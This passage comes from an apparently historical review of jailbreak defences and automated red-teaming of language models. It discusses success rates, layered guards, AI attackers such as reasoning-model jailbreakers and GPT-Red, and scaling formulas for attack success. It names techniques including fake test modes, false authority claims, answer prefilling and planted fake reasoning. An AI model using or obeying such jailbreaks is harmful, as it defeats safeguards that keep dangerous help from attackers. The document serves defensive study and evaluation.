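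Anthropic also says the final system's refusal rate is 87% lower than the original's. That figure compares 0.05% with the 0.38% measured on the 2025 version, which had different rules and was tested on a small sample. The final system's rate is about a third lower than that of the older system in the table.

No participant found a universal jailbreak of the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Bounty participants had also failed to find one for the version with a small model in front, but more expert attackers outside the programme succeeded with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty therefore gives only a lower bound on what experts can do.

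### From research to products

Anthropic first used the classifiers in a product with Claude Opus 4, a step it announced on May 22, 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). At first, the classifiers covered only biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but could not rule it out.

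When somebody reports a new jailbreak, Anthropic aims to strengthen the classifiers within days to weeks. A language model writes many variations on the attack, and the company trains a classifier on them. In its research, this worked well against similar attacks and less well against different ones.

OpenAI also changed how it trains the model itself. In December 2024 it introduced deliberative alignment, a training method for models that reason in writing before they answer. Ordinary refusal training shows a model which answers people prefer and leaves it to infer the rules. Deliberative alignment teaches the model the text of the safety policy and has it practise working out how the policy applies to a request. A second model that can see the policy rewards good answers. In principle, this should help with requests disguised in unfamiliar ways, because a model that decodes a request in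 its reasoning can then check it against the policy. The model can still reach the wrong conclusion, so OpenAI uses monitors as well.

### How long experts need

The AI Security Institute credits these layers and faster patching for the best-known sign of progress, an increase in the time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse. They needed 10 minutes for one leading system and over 7 hours for another released six months later. An attack that was already public worked on the first system, but the experts had to invent one for the second, which the Institute expects would take a novice far longer. Both jailbreaks worked about equally well once found, and the Institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested.

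The comparison is fairly good evidence that the later system was harder to break, but poor evidence of how much harder. If an expert is equally likely to succeed in any minute of the search, two equally strong systems would produce a gap this large in the same direction about once in 43 comparisons, and a 95% confidence interval for the true ratio would run from just over 1 to about 1,600. Even these figures assume that the experts spent the 10 minutes searching, when they mostly had to apply something they already knew.

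The comparison also does not establish a trend over time, because the Institute did not name the two systems or say whether one company made both. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from December 2025, Xander Davies of the Institute reported a tenfold difference between providers, which could account for much of a 40-fold difference between two models. But the experts had six more months of practice by the time they attacked the second system, which would make the improvement look smaller than it was.

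Protection is just as uneven within a single model. Davies described a model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harms. Someone who tested it only on fraud or hate speech would conclude that safeguards had hardly improved. Open-weight models took about as little time to jailbreak as the worst-defended hosted ones.

If expert time grew 40-fold every six months, a system released six months after the 7-hour one would have taken about 280 hours to jailbreak. The newer timings are much shorter, although they concern another subject. In spring 2026 the Institute found a universal jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks for agents. The Decoder reports that finding it took six hours. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the Institute could not verify how well the final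 version worked. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also reports that it took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT, probably in the same test.

Six hours may still be an improvement for cyber safeguards, given how quickly experts had broken safeguards outside biology. But nobody has published an earlier cyber timing for a comparable OpenAI model. Cyber safeguards are also harder to build without blocking honest work, because defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers.

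### Capability and investment

The Institute tested whether models become safer as they become more capable, without extra safety work, and found a weak relationship. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with how well they resisted attacks saved from its 2025 agent competition with Gray Swan. More capable models did slightly better on average (a correlation of 0.31), but differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097).

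The correlation is imprecise because Gray Swan ran the saved attacks on only 19 models, so the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from slightly below zero to 0.67. The attacks also tested whether agents would follow their rules, which is a different skill from refusing to explain how to grow a pathogen. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that more capable models are reliably more robust.

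The Institute concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort and money developers put into them. The contrast between 5 hours and 10 minutes is stronger evidence for this than the correlation, because both times come from the same model, so its capability cannot explain the difference. The Institute notes that the difference may be partly because requests about biological weapons are easier to guard against, since fewer harmless requests resemble them. It did not measure what companies spent.

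A more capable model can even help an attacker, who can use a language or code that the model understands but a weaker monitor doesn't. But defenders do benefit from making the classifier more capable. When Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes on the same data, the larger ones caught more attacks.

Results from July 2026 also fit the Institute's explanation. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of the test by Timm and colleagues, puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak at under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and as little as $24 for Grok 4.5 if the attacker only wants help with cyberattacks. The search found none for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. Amazon researchers had, however, got past Claude Fable 5's classifiers in June.

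FAR.AI adds that every weakness it found has a known defence already running in another company's product. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an A100, a data-centre chip. At an assumed dollar an hour, that would cost $700,000, or 50 times the $14,000. The $14,000 figure is for an attacker with little skill who uses FAR.AI's tools, and an expert might need much less.

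### DeepSeek-V4-Pro

In May 2026, FAR.AI found almost no such protection in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, sent it requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. It refused all of them in plain form, but three simple attacks got past nearly every refusal:

| Attack | Success rate | Attacker's time |
|---|---|---|
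| A public jailbreak, written for DeepSeek-V3.2, that pretends to switch on a test mode | 100% | 15 minutes |
| A false claim of special authority | 99.6% | 45 minutes |
| Starting the model's answer for it, as if a safety check had passed | 99.6% | 150 minutes |

The public jailbreak had circulated on social media and worked unchanged on the new model. Attackers had pretended to switch on special modes since the early days of ChatGPT. The third attack relies on the same weakness that Wei and colleagues exploited in 2023 when they made models begin their replies by agreeing. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and programming, whereas the disguises that got past Anthropic's older classifiers made Claude much worse at science.

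DeepSeek can't patch downloaded copies of its model, but that explains only part of this. Struppek and colleagues attacked the model through DeepSeek's own paid service, where the company could have added classifiers and blocked a jailbreak that was already public.

The failure also limits what safeguards on other models can achieve. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated that V4-Pro was about eight months behind the best models in overall capability. If the same gap applies to dangerous knowledge, strong safeguards on a leading model keep that knowledge from unskilled attackers for about eight months. After that, they could get it from a weakly defended model in 15 minutes. The AI Security Institute calls such a delay an "adaptation buffer" and argues that governments and others can use the time to prepare.

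### Which layers work together

A company without Anthropic's resources can buy or download separate guards. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) tested which combinations of defences are worth using. They ran 19 attacks on six models without added defences and chose five of the most effective. They then tried these five against combinations drawn from 15 defences, each of which checks the prompt, modifies it, or checks the answer.

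Some developers had already made considerable progress by the first round. On GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, persona prompts from 2023 such as DAN and AIM succeeded at most 1% of the time, less often than the plain request. Prompts that disguised the request inside another task still succeeded 98% of the time on GPT-4o and 60% on Claude Sonnet 4.

Most of the reduction in attack success came from guards. The best single guard on prompts, WildGuard, reduced attack success by 79.9%, while no method of modifying the prompt reduced it by more than 18.1% on its own. The table gives the three combinations that Luo and Han recommend. Usefulness is how often a judge model rated the system's answers higher than a reference model's. The last column is the share of 250 harmless prompts, written to look suspicious, that GPT-5.4-mini rejected with each combination in place.

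| Combination | Reduction in attack success | Change in usefulness | Added delay | Harmless prompts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two guards on the prompt, one modification, three guards on the answer | 97.4% | −9.2% | 2.16 seconds | 7.6% |
| Two guards on the prompt, two on the answer | 94.6% | −7.8% | 0.48 seconds | 8.0% |
| Two small guards on the prompt | 86.7% | −9.6% | None | 1.2% |

Checking both the prompt and the answer worked better than adding more guards in one place. Three guards on the prompt reduced attack success by 94.2%, about the same as the four guards in the second row, but lowered usefulness by 9.9%. The reductions in the table were measured on two old models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5. On GPT-5.4-mini and a small Gemini model, the three combinations reduced attack success by 85% to 100%.

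Adding a guard helps less than simple multiplication suggests. If two guards made independent mistakes, then

share of attacks that pass both = share that pass the first × share that pass the second

WildGuard let through about 20% of the successful attacks, and PromptGuard, a much smaller model, let through about 46%. If their misses were independent, the two together would have let through about 9%, but they let through 13%. These figures are averages over five different attacks, so the calculation is rough, but it suggests that the guards tend to miss the same prompts. Cunningham and colleagues had found the same overlap in pairs of separate classifiers, and less of it when they combined a classifier with a probe.

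Luo and Han chose their attacks for success against undefended models and did not adapt them to the defences. They also left out multi-turn conversations and the best-defended models, on which the attacks rarely worked in pilot runs. Adaptive attacks could greatly change the results. Nasr and colleagues had bypassed PromptGuard in more than 90% of cases, though they used prompt injections. *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, another FAR.AI study, describes an attack that defeats the layers one at a time. It succeeded 71% of the time on a test system where conventional attacks never succeeded.

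### When the layers went into use and when they broke

| Safeguard | In use | First documented break |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberative alignment | Introduced December 2024 | No separate date, because testers attack the whole system |
| Constitutional Classifiers, public demonstration | February 3, 2025 | By February 10, 2025 |
| Constitutional Classifiers on Claude Opus 4 | May 22, 2025 | By the third quarter of 2025, by FAR.AI |
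| Exchange classifier behind a small model | Tested on Claude Opus 4, not announced as a product | By January 2026, by outside experts |
| Exchange classifier behind a probe | Trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, from December 1, 2025 | No universal jailbreak found by January 2026 |
| OpenAI's cyber safeguards for GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Spring 2026, by the AI Security Institute |

The date for Claude Opus 4 comes from *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), a FAR.AI newsletter. It reports critical weaknesses in the safeguards of Opus 4 and GPT-5 and says FAR.AI worked with Anthropic and OpenAI to reduce the risks. Anthropic reports that government testers also found weaknesses in its classifiers, some before deployment and some after.

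On February 17, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. People testing the safeguards found every break in the table, so the dates don't show when a real attacker first succeeded.

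## 2025 and 2026: AI models as attackers, and formulas for how often attacks succeed

In 2023, PAIR used a language model to write jailbreaks, but inside a search program that people had designed. By 2025, an ordinary commercial model could plan and run an attack by itself once somebody gave it a goal. Automation also produced enough data for researchers to fit formulas for how often attacks succeed. Such a formula can forecast how much effort a successful attack will take, if it also holds for models and attackers outside the data it was fitted to.

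### Reasoning models that attack in conversation

A reasoning model works through a problem in writing, hidden from the other side of the conversation, before it replies. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) had four such models (DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B) try to jailbreak nine others. Each attacker received one set of instructions, which named a harmful goal, listed some persuasive techniques and advised it to escalate gradually. It then held a ten-turn conversation with the target without further help. Each attacker tried 70 goals, from cybercrime to poisons, on each target, for a total of 2,520 conversations.

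Three judge models scored every reply from the target between 0 and 5. Only a 5 counted as a jailbreak, and the researchers reserved it for guidance detailed enough for a layperson to follow. That standard is strict for a single reply, but the overall success rate of 97.14% is a much more generous measure, because it counts a goal as a success if any of its 360 replies, across all targets and attackers, scored a 5. Of the 70 goals, 68 met that test. Single replies scored a 5 far less often, from 2.31% of the time for drugs to 7.89% for cybercrime. Those rates include the opening turns, when the attacker had usually not yet asked for anything harmful.

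The table gives the share of goals on which at least one of the four attackers succeeded, with the 95% intervals that Hagendorff and colleagues calculated.

| Target | Goals achieved | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2.9% | 1% to 10% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.9% | 23% to 45% |
| o4-mini | 34.3% | 24% to 46% |
| GPT-4o | 61.4% | 50% to 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.4% | 60% to 81% |
| Qwen3 30B | 71.4% | 60% to 81% |
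| DeepSeek-V3 | 90.0% | 81% to 95% |

Capability does not explain this order well. Llama 3.1 70B, released in 2024, resisted attacks better than the newer and more capable Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The attackers differed just as much. DeepSeek-R1 achieved 90% of the goals on at least one target, Grok 3 Mini 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 71% and Qwen3 235B only 13%. Qwen3 often revealed its plan to the target, and sometimes confused its role and argued for safety. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini usually stopped once they had an answer, while Grok 3 Mini kept asking for more detail.

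In a control experiment, the researchers put the requests to the targets directly. No target gave a top-scoring answer to more than 4.3% of them, so the conversations made a large difference. In a second control, DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, attacked with the same instructions, and only four of 900 replies scored a 5. DeepSeek built R1 and V3 from the same base model, so the training in reasoning probably accounts for much of R1's success. Such training is not enough by itself, however, because Qwen3 also had it and failed.

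The attackers used few new ideas. They flattered the target or built rapport in 85% of their messages, claimed an educational or research purpose in 69%, and described a hypothetical situation in 66%. Most of these techniques were listed in their instructions. A 2023 forecast that attackers would automate role-play and persuasion would have been right about this attack.

The published version, from February 2026, also tested a defence that was not in the August 2025 preprint. The researchers added a fixed reminder to every message the target received, telling it to refuse if the conversation had been moving towards harm. Only five of DeepSeek-R1's 900 messages then drew a top-scoring answer. If that counts as a defence, the response time was about six months. But the researchers did not adapt the attack to the reminder or measure how often it caused refusals in harmless conversations. They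 also could not check whether all the harmful answers were correct.

### Attackers that learn from their attempts

The models in that experiment did not carry anything over from one conversation to the next. Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* describes a system from the bank Capital One that does. It draws on a public collection of about 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 jailbreak tactics, which give more than 8 trillion combinations of one request with two tactics. An existing method, WildTeaming, picks combinations at random, while Capital One's system estimates which are likely to work and updates the estimate after every attempt. Over 10,000 attempts, it more than doubled WildTeaming's success rate on three open-weight models. Each run took 70 to 120 GPU hours. The researchers did not test it on closed commercial models.

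What the system learned on one model also helped it attack another. Most of its successes came from fiction, role-play, obfuscation and false claims of legitimacy, so it made better use of known weaknesses and did not find new ones.

OpenAI trained an attacker on a much larger scale, with about as much computing power as it uses for reinforcement learning on a recent production model. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, started from GPT-5.5 and trained it mainly to write prompt injections. The attacker earned a reward when its injection worked, and the defending models earned one for resisting it and finishing the user's task. As the defenders learned to resist one attack, the attacker had to find another. Against only one defender, the attacker tended to settle on a narrow set of tricks, so the researchers trained it against many.

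They then tested GPT-Red on scenarios from the late-2025 competition on indirect injections, with GPT-5.1 as the target. With one attempt and no practice, GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human participants. It did much better when it could try its attacks on the target first, and GPT-Red did better still. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not produce.

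One of GPT-Red's best attacks planted text that looked like the target's own earlier reasoning. Human participants in the late-2025 competition had already used this strategy, although OpenAI describes it as new when GPT-Red discovered it. The strategy had the highest success rate of the 27 that Dziemian and colleagues identified in the competition. GPT-Red may well have found it independently, but a defender who had studied the competition would have known about it.

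OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In the competition scenarios, GPT-Red's success rate against the new model was below 4%. In a test of fake-reasoning attacks, GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1. Resistance was lower, between just over 50% and 89%, in tests that used GPT-Red's strongest attacks or types of task left out of the training. All of these tests except the human ones used GPT-Red, which had helped to train the model, so a different attacker might do better. GPT-Red was also trained less on jailbreaks for harmful content, so the results are weaker evidence about those.

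### From a published paper to a working attack

Until recently, anyone who wanted to use a complicated jailbreak from a research paper had to work out the method and write the code. *Paper2Skill* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automated most of this. A language model extracts the attack's steps, the conditions it needs and the parts that can vary, citing the passage behind each claim. Software then packages this as a "Skill", a set of instructions and templates that another model can apply to any test request.

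The researchers built 30 Skills and compared six of them with the results in the original papers. Across 1,960 planned tests, the attacks succeeded 76% of the time. The average across the six papers was 72.65%, close to the 72.86% the papers reported. That agreement is partly luck, since results for individual methods ranged from 34 percentage points below the original figure to 37.5 above it. The Skills prepare all their messages in advance, so they cannot fully reproduce a method such as PAIR that reacts to the target's replies.

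Building a Skill took an average of about 33,000 tokens per paper, which a model can process in minutes. This is good evidence that the time from publication to use is shrinking for complicated attacks, although Wu and colleagues counted tokens and did not time the whole process. Simple attacks were already quick to use, since people could copy and paste DAN in 2023. *JailbreakSkill* (2026) also lets the attacking system expand its library during use, by adding new ways of rewriting a prompt once they have passed a check.

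Defenders can use the same tools to test a model against the attack in a new paper on the day it appears. Researchers may also help defenders by withholding details. Paper2Skill had a success rate of 33% when it used only the opening part of the papers, compared with 61% when it used excerpts from the beginning, middle and end.

### The capability-gap curve

To learn which attackers can beat which targets, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models. They first retrained 22 open-weight models to remove their refusals, so that none would decline to attack. The attackers used four methods that imitate human jailbreakers, including PAIR and TAP, on 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts at each.

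The researchers measured capability by MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its score. Success correlated more closely with scores on the social-science questions than with scores on the science and engineering questions, perhaps because persuading a model draws on some of the same abilities as understanding people. Targets with higher scores were harder to jailbreak, and success dropped quickly once the target's score passed the attacker's.

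To turn this into a forecast, Panfilov and colleagues converted each score *x* to logit(*x*) = ln(*x* / (1 − *x*)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 100%. The curve is then

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

The two numbers are typical values across the targets. For a human attacker, the researchers assumed a score of 89.8%. Putting that into the formula gives these forecasts:

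| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Forecast success of a human attacker |
|---|---|
| 80% | 64% |
| 89.8% | 31% |
| 95% | 11% |
| 98% | 2% |

The curve suggests that human attackers may become ineffective against future models. It has passed one test on models not used to fit it. A version fitted only to targets from the Qwen2.5 family closely matched the results on leading models from Google and OpenAI.

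There are also reasons to doubt the forecast. Four early Llama models were far more robust than their scores implied, probably because of how Meta had trained them, and the researchers left them out of the forecast. The forecast is also very sensitive to small differences between high scores. Raising a target's score from 95% to 98% cuts the forecast success rate by almost four-fifths, but at that level a few errors in the test's answer key could affect the score as much as real ability does.

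The curve also depends on general test scores being a good measure of attacking skill. Panfilov and colleagues warned that this might not hold for specially trained attackers, and it appears not to hold for GPT-Red. Training GPT-5.5 on attacks to produce GPT-Red made it a much better attacker, but would hardly change its score on a test of general knowledge.

### What human attackers have managed

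Panfilov and colleagues did not test human attackers, but the late-2025 competition did, so it offers a partial check. Dziemian and colleagues compared the attackers' success on each model with that model's score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The correlation was −0.31, in the direction the curve implies but not statistically significant (*p* = 0.3). With only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.74 to 0.29. Attacks saved from an earlier competition had shown an equally weak relationship (R² = 0.097).

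Companies' training methods seemed to matter more than capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on GPQA, but attackers succeeded on 8.5% of attempts against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Within the Claude family, the more capable models were more robust, with attack success rates of 0.5% for Opus 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% for Haiku 4.5. These three models probably had similar safety training, which would make any effect of capability easier to see.

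The competition does not refute the curve, because all 13 of its models were fairly capable, and a relationship tends to be harder to detect across a narrow range of capability. The targets of Panfilov and colleagues ranged from a model with a billion parameters to OpenAI's o3. The competition also measured prompt injections, not requests for harmful content.

Another set of human attacks suggests that how a model uses its capability matters. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), 40 red-teamers attacked OpenAI's o1-preview at five settings for how long it reasoned before answering. At the lowest setting, they needed an average of 11.0 attempts for a success. At the next, they still succeeded but needed an average of 16.8 attempts, about 50% more.

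The forecast seems most plausible for someone who works alone, makes a few attempts and gets no help from AI. Few serious attackers will fit that description. People in the competition made an average of about 585 attempts each. Attackers can also hand the work to a model, which makes them more capable as the available models improve. Experts at the AI Security Institute have also broken every system they tested.

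### What repetition does

If each attempt succeeds with an independent chance *p*, at least one of *k* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* = 0.001 and *k* = 1,000, this gives 63%. The calculation assumes that every request has the same chance, but in practice a model may nearly always refuse one request and answer another every few tries. The Beta distribution is a common way to describe this variation. It has parameters α and β, and its average is α / (α + β). When α is small, most requests have a chance close to zero and a few have a much higher one.

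Averaging the formula over a Beta distribution gives

average chance of success = 1 − [Γ(α + β) × Γ(β + *k*)] / [Γ(β) × Γ(α + β + *k*)]

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The table compares a system where every request has a 0.1% chance with one where the chances follow Beta(0.1, 99.9), which has the same average.

| Attempts per request | Same chance for every request | Chances vary |
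|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.7% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 21% |
| 10,000 | More than 99.9% | 37% |

These systems would look the same in a test with one attempt per request, but after 1,000 attempts per request, the attacker would get answers to three times as many requests from one as from the other. In the varied system, more than half of the requests have less than a one in 100,000 chance of being answered on each attempt, so even 10,000 attempts at one of them would usually get no answer.

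The chance of success seems to have varied between scenarios in the competition results for Claude Opus 4.5, since attackers succeeded in 35% of the scenarios, far below the 80% that equal chances would have produced. A Beta distribution with the same average success rate and an α of about 0.19 reproduces the 35%, and implies that doubling the number of attempts would have raised it to only about 42%. This calculation is rough because attackers did not spread their attempts evenly and learned as they went.

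### Forecasting from small tests to large ones

Researchers noticed regular patterns in such results before they could explain them. In April 2024 Anthropic described many-shot jailbreaking, which fills one long prompt with examples of a model answering harmful questions. Success followed a power law in the number of examples, so each tenfold increase in examples had a similar proportional effect. The attack became possible because developers had enabled models to accept much longer prompts.

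Best-of-N jailbreaking, from December 2024, makes small random changes to a request, such as altering individual characters, and resubmits it until one version works. John Hughes and colleagues found that success followed a power law here too, this time in the number of attempts *N*:

−log(success rate) ≈ *a* × *N*^(−*b*)

This is surprising at first, because the chance that every attempt at a single request fails should shrink exponentially with more attempts, which is much faster. The difference arises because some requests are harder than others. Attacks succeed on the easy requests early, and the remaining ones are increasingly hard, so progress slows.

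Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this explanation into a forecasting method called SABER. A tester makes perhaps 100 attempts at each request, counts the successes and estimates α from them. For large numbers of attempts, the Beta formula simplifies to

share still unbroken after *N* attempts ≈ share unbroken after *n* attempts × (*n* / *N*)^α

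Suppose 60% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts and α is 0.3. After 1,000 attempts, that share should fall to 60% × 0.1^0.3, or about 30%, so the attack success rate would rise from 40% to about 70%.

The researchers used 100 attempts to predict the success rate at 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. (Elsewhere the paper gives the error as 1.25 points.) The forecast covers only a tenfold increase in attempts, and attackers with automated tools may make far more than 1,000.

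The simplified formula is accurate only when *n* is large compared with β. In the Beta(0.1, 99.9) example, where β is nearly 100, extrapolating from the result at 100 attempts would give a success rate of 26% at 1,000 attempts, but the correct figure is 21%. Feng and colleagues found that β was usually below 2 for common jailbreaks, which makes this error negligible, and they provide a correction for other cases.

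As in *Fair ASR*, the ranking of attacks changed with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1 mini, an attack that makes random changes to the text started behind a specially trained attacking model but had overtaken it by the 15th attempt.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, a study from Harvard's Kempner Institute, asked when the slow pattern gives way to a fast one. They describe two regimes, in which *C*, ν and μ are constants fitted to the data:

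- Polynomial: share unbroken after *k* attempts ≈ *C* × *k*^(−ν)
- Polynomial and exponential: share unbroken after *k* attempts ≈ *C* × *k*^(−ν) × e^(−μ*k*)

The polynomial regime follows the same pattern as in SABER, with ν in place of α. It applies when each attempt has almost no chance of success on some requests, so a few remain unbroken even after many attempts. The exponential term appears when an attack has some minimum chance of success on every request. If that minimum is 1%, μ is about 0.01 and the extra factor after 1,000 attempts is roughly 0.00004, so the attack will have succeeded on practically every request.

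Halder and colleagues saw the change in Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model. It followed the polynomial pattern without an attack, but failures fell much faster when the prompt included an adversarial suffix. A stronger OpenAI model, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to the polynomial pattern even under attack. Two models are too few to show that capability causes the difference. The theory behind the regimes also describes a highly simplified text generator.

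How much a limit on attempts helps a defender depends on the regime. In the polynomial regime with an exponent of 0.1, doubling the attempts reduces the share of unbroken requests by only about 7%, so most of the damage comes early and the limit has to be very low to help. In the exponential regime, a limit of 100 attempts instead of 1,000 could protect many requests that would otherwise almost certainly be broken. But no request is really safe in that regime, so the defender has more reason to fix the weakness than to limit attempts.

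### The cost of attack and the cost of defence

Defenders can spend computing power too, mainly on adversarial training. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, measured how much each side has to spend to keep up with the other. They trained models of many sizes, from 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters, against gradient-search attacks, and calculated how much computing an attacker needed to succeed 2% of the time. In simplified form, their result was

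attack cost for a fixed success rate ∝ (cost of adversarial training)^*s*, with *s* below 1

If *s* were 0.5, a defender who spent four times as much would make the attacker spend only twice as much. The attacker had this advantage at every model size tested.

But the attacker's advantage shrank as the models grew. If that trend continued far enough, attacking a large model would take more resources than defending it. Nobody knows whether it will. Size alone did not reliably protect a model. Without adversarial training, a 6.7-billion-parameter model was easier to fool in spam detection than one about a fiftieth of its size.

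Most of this evidence comes from models that sort text into two categories, such as spam and ordinary email, rather than from chatbots that refuse requests. The comparison also treats one attack as equivalent to one training run, even though a single training run protects every user's copy of the model and the attacker in these experiments had to search again for each new input. The attacker would not need to repeat the search if one result worked on many requests, as the suffixes of 2023 did.

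*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) applies the same idea to jailbreaks, measuring every attack by the computing power it uses. On Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, the benefit of a larger model varied by attack. A single figure for the computing power needed to break a model would therefore hide the differences between attacks.

The training of GPT-5.6 is the closest thing to a test of heavy defensive spending on a leading model. The result favored the defender, but OpenAI has not published how the attacker's cost rose with each increase in training, so we can't tell whether *s* is above or below 1 at that scale.

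### Failures too rare for a test to find

SABER forecasts what happens when somebody repeats a known set of requests. A company about to release a model has a different problem, because millions of users will send requests that no tester has tried. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Erik Jones and colleagues, addresses this by estimating the chance that each test query produces an unwanted behaviour. That chance can be far too small for the behaviour to appear in an ordinary test.

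The forecast then uses the highest of these chances. The highest chance is usually higher in a larger set of queries, just as the worst flood in a century is usually worse than the worst in a decade. Engineers use extreme-value distributions to estimate floods larger than any on record, and the researchers fit the same kind of distribution to the highest chances. A developer could use the result to estimate how many queries a model can handle before it is likely to produce harmful output, such as dangerous instructions.

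The method assumes that the test queries resemble the ones users will send. For ordinary use, developers can get suitable queries from past traffic or a small trial release, and the researchers hope that past queries will be representative of future ones for many kinds of risk. Jailbreaks are a hard case, because attackers look for queries unlike those the developer has tested. The researchers also suggest updating the forecast during deployment, which would make it less sensitive to differences between test queries and real ones, but also closer to monitoring than to a forecast made in advance.

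### Where extrapolation fails

All these formulas extend a pattern in the data to more attempts or a more capable model. Errors by the judge can create such a pattern even when no attack succeeds. If a judge wrongly counts one failed attempt in 1,000 as a success, and its mistakes are independent, 1,000 attempts per request against a perfectly safe model will produce at least one false "jailbreak" for about 63% of requests. Somebody therefore has to check the recorded successes by hand, especially in tests with many attempts.

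A real attacker's attempts may not be independent. Wallace and colleagues found that, with the same number of queries, an attacker who could learn from each reply succeeded more often than one who made separate attempts, and the difference grew with the number of queries. A forecast that assumes independence would therefore be too low for an attacker who learns. A forecast for 1,000 attempts would be too high if the provider banned the attacker's account after 50 suspicious messages.

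The success rate can also change partway through, when attackers discover a better strategy. In the 2025 competition, the number of successes against each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. But for several models, successes began to rise faster somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues think this may be when people found an effective strategy and began reusing it. For those models, a forecast based on only the first 4,000 attempts would have been too low, and the earlier data would not have shown when the rate would change.

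A patch can instead make a forecast too high. The jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues tested worked 69% of the time on the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and 67% of the time on the June version. A straight line through those two points forecasts about 64% for November, but the actual figure was 10%. Feng and colleagues warn that the values fitted with their method are specific to a set of requests and may change with different requests. The values also depend on the attack, the target and the judge, so an update to the model makes the old ones obsolete. A tester can fit new values from about 100 attempts per request, but should include attacks adapted to the update.

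## June and July 2026: the suspension of Claude Fable 5 over a jailbreak

A success rate measures how often an attack works, but not how much harm a successful attack makes possible. In June 2026, three days after its release, Claude Fable 5 went offline for 19 days because of a dispute over how much harm a jailbreak could enable. The US government treated the bypass of the model's cyber safeguards as a threat to national security, while Anthropic considered it minor.

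### From release to return

In April, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws in critical software. On June 9 it released two versions of an improved model. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity.

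Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs the next few days, mostly from unnamed sources. One source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection. On the evening of June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning.

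An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on June 12 trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. The formal order, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from the two models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

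*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes this as the first use of such powers to restrict an AI model. The powers were poorly suited to a jailbreak, because the order as written left the bypass available to any American. It worked as a recall only because Anthropic could not separate Americans from everyone else.

On June 26 the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

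### What the researchers did

Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, has given the most detailed outside account of Amazon's report. She helped create the Pentagon's first programme to reward people for reporting software flaws. Anthropic sent her the report and asked for her opinion, and she told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her for it (quoted in Willison, 2026).

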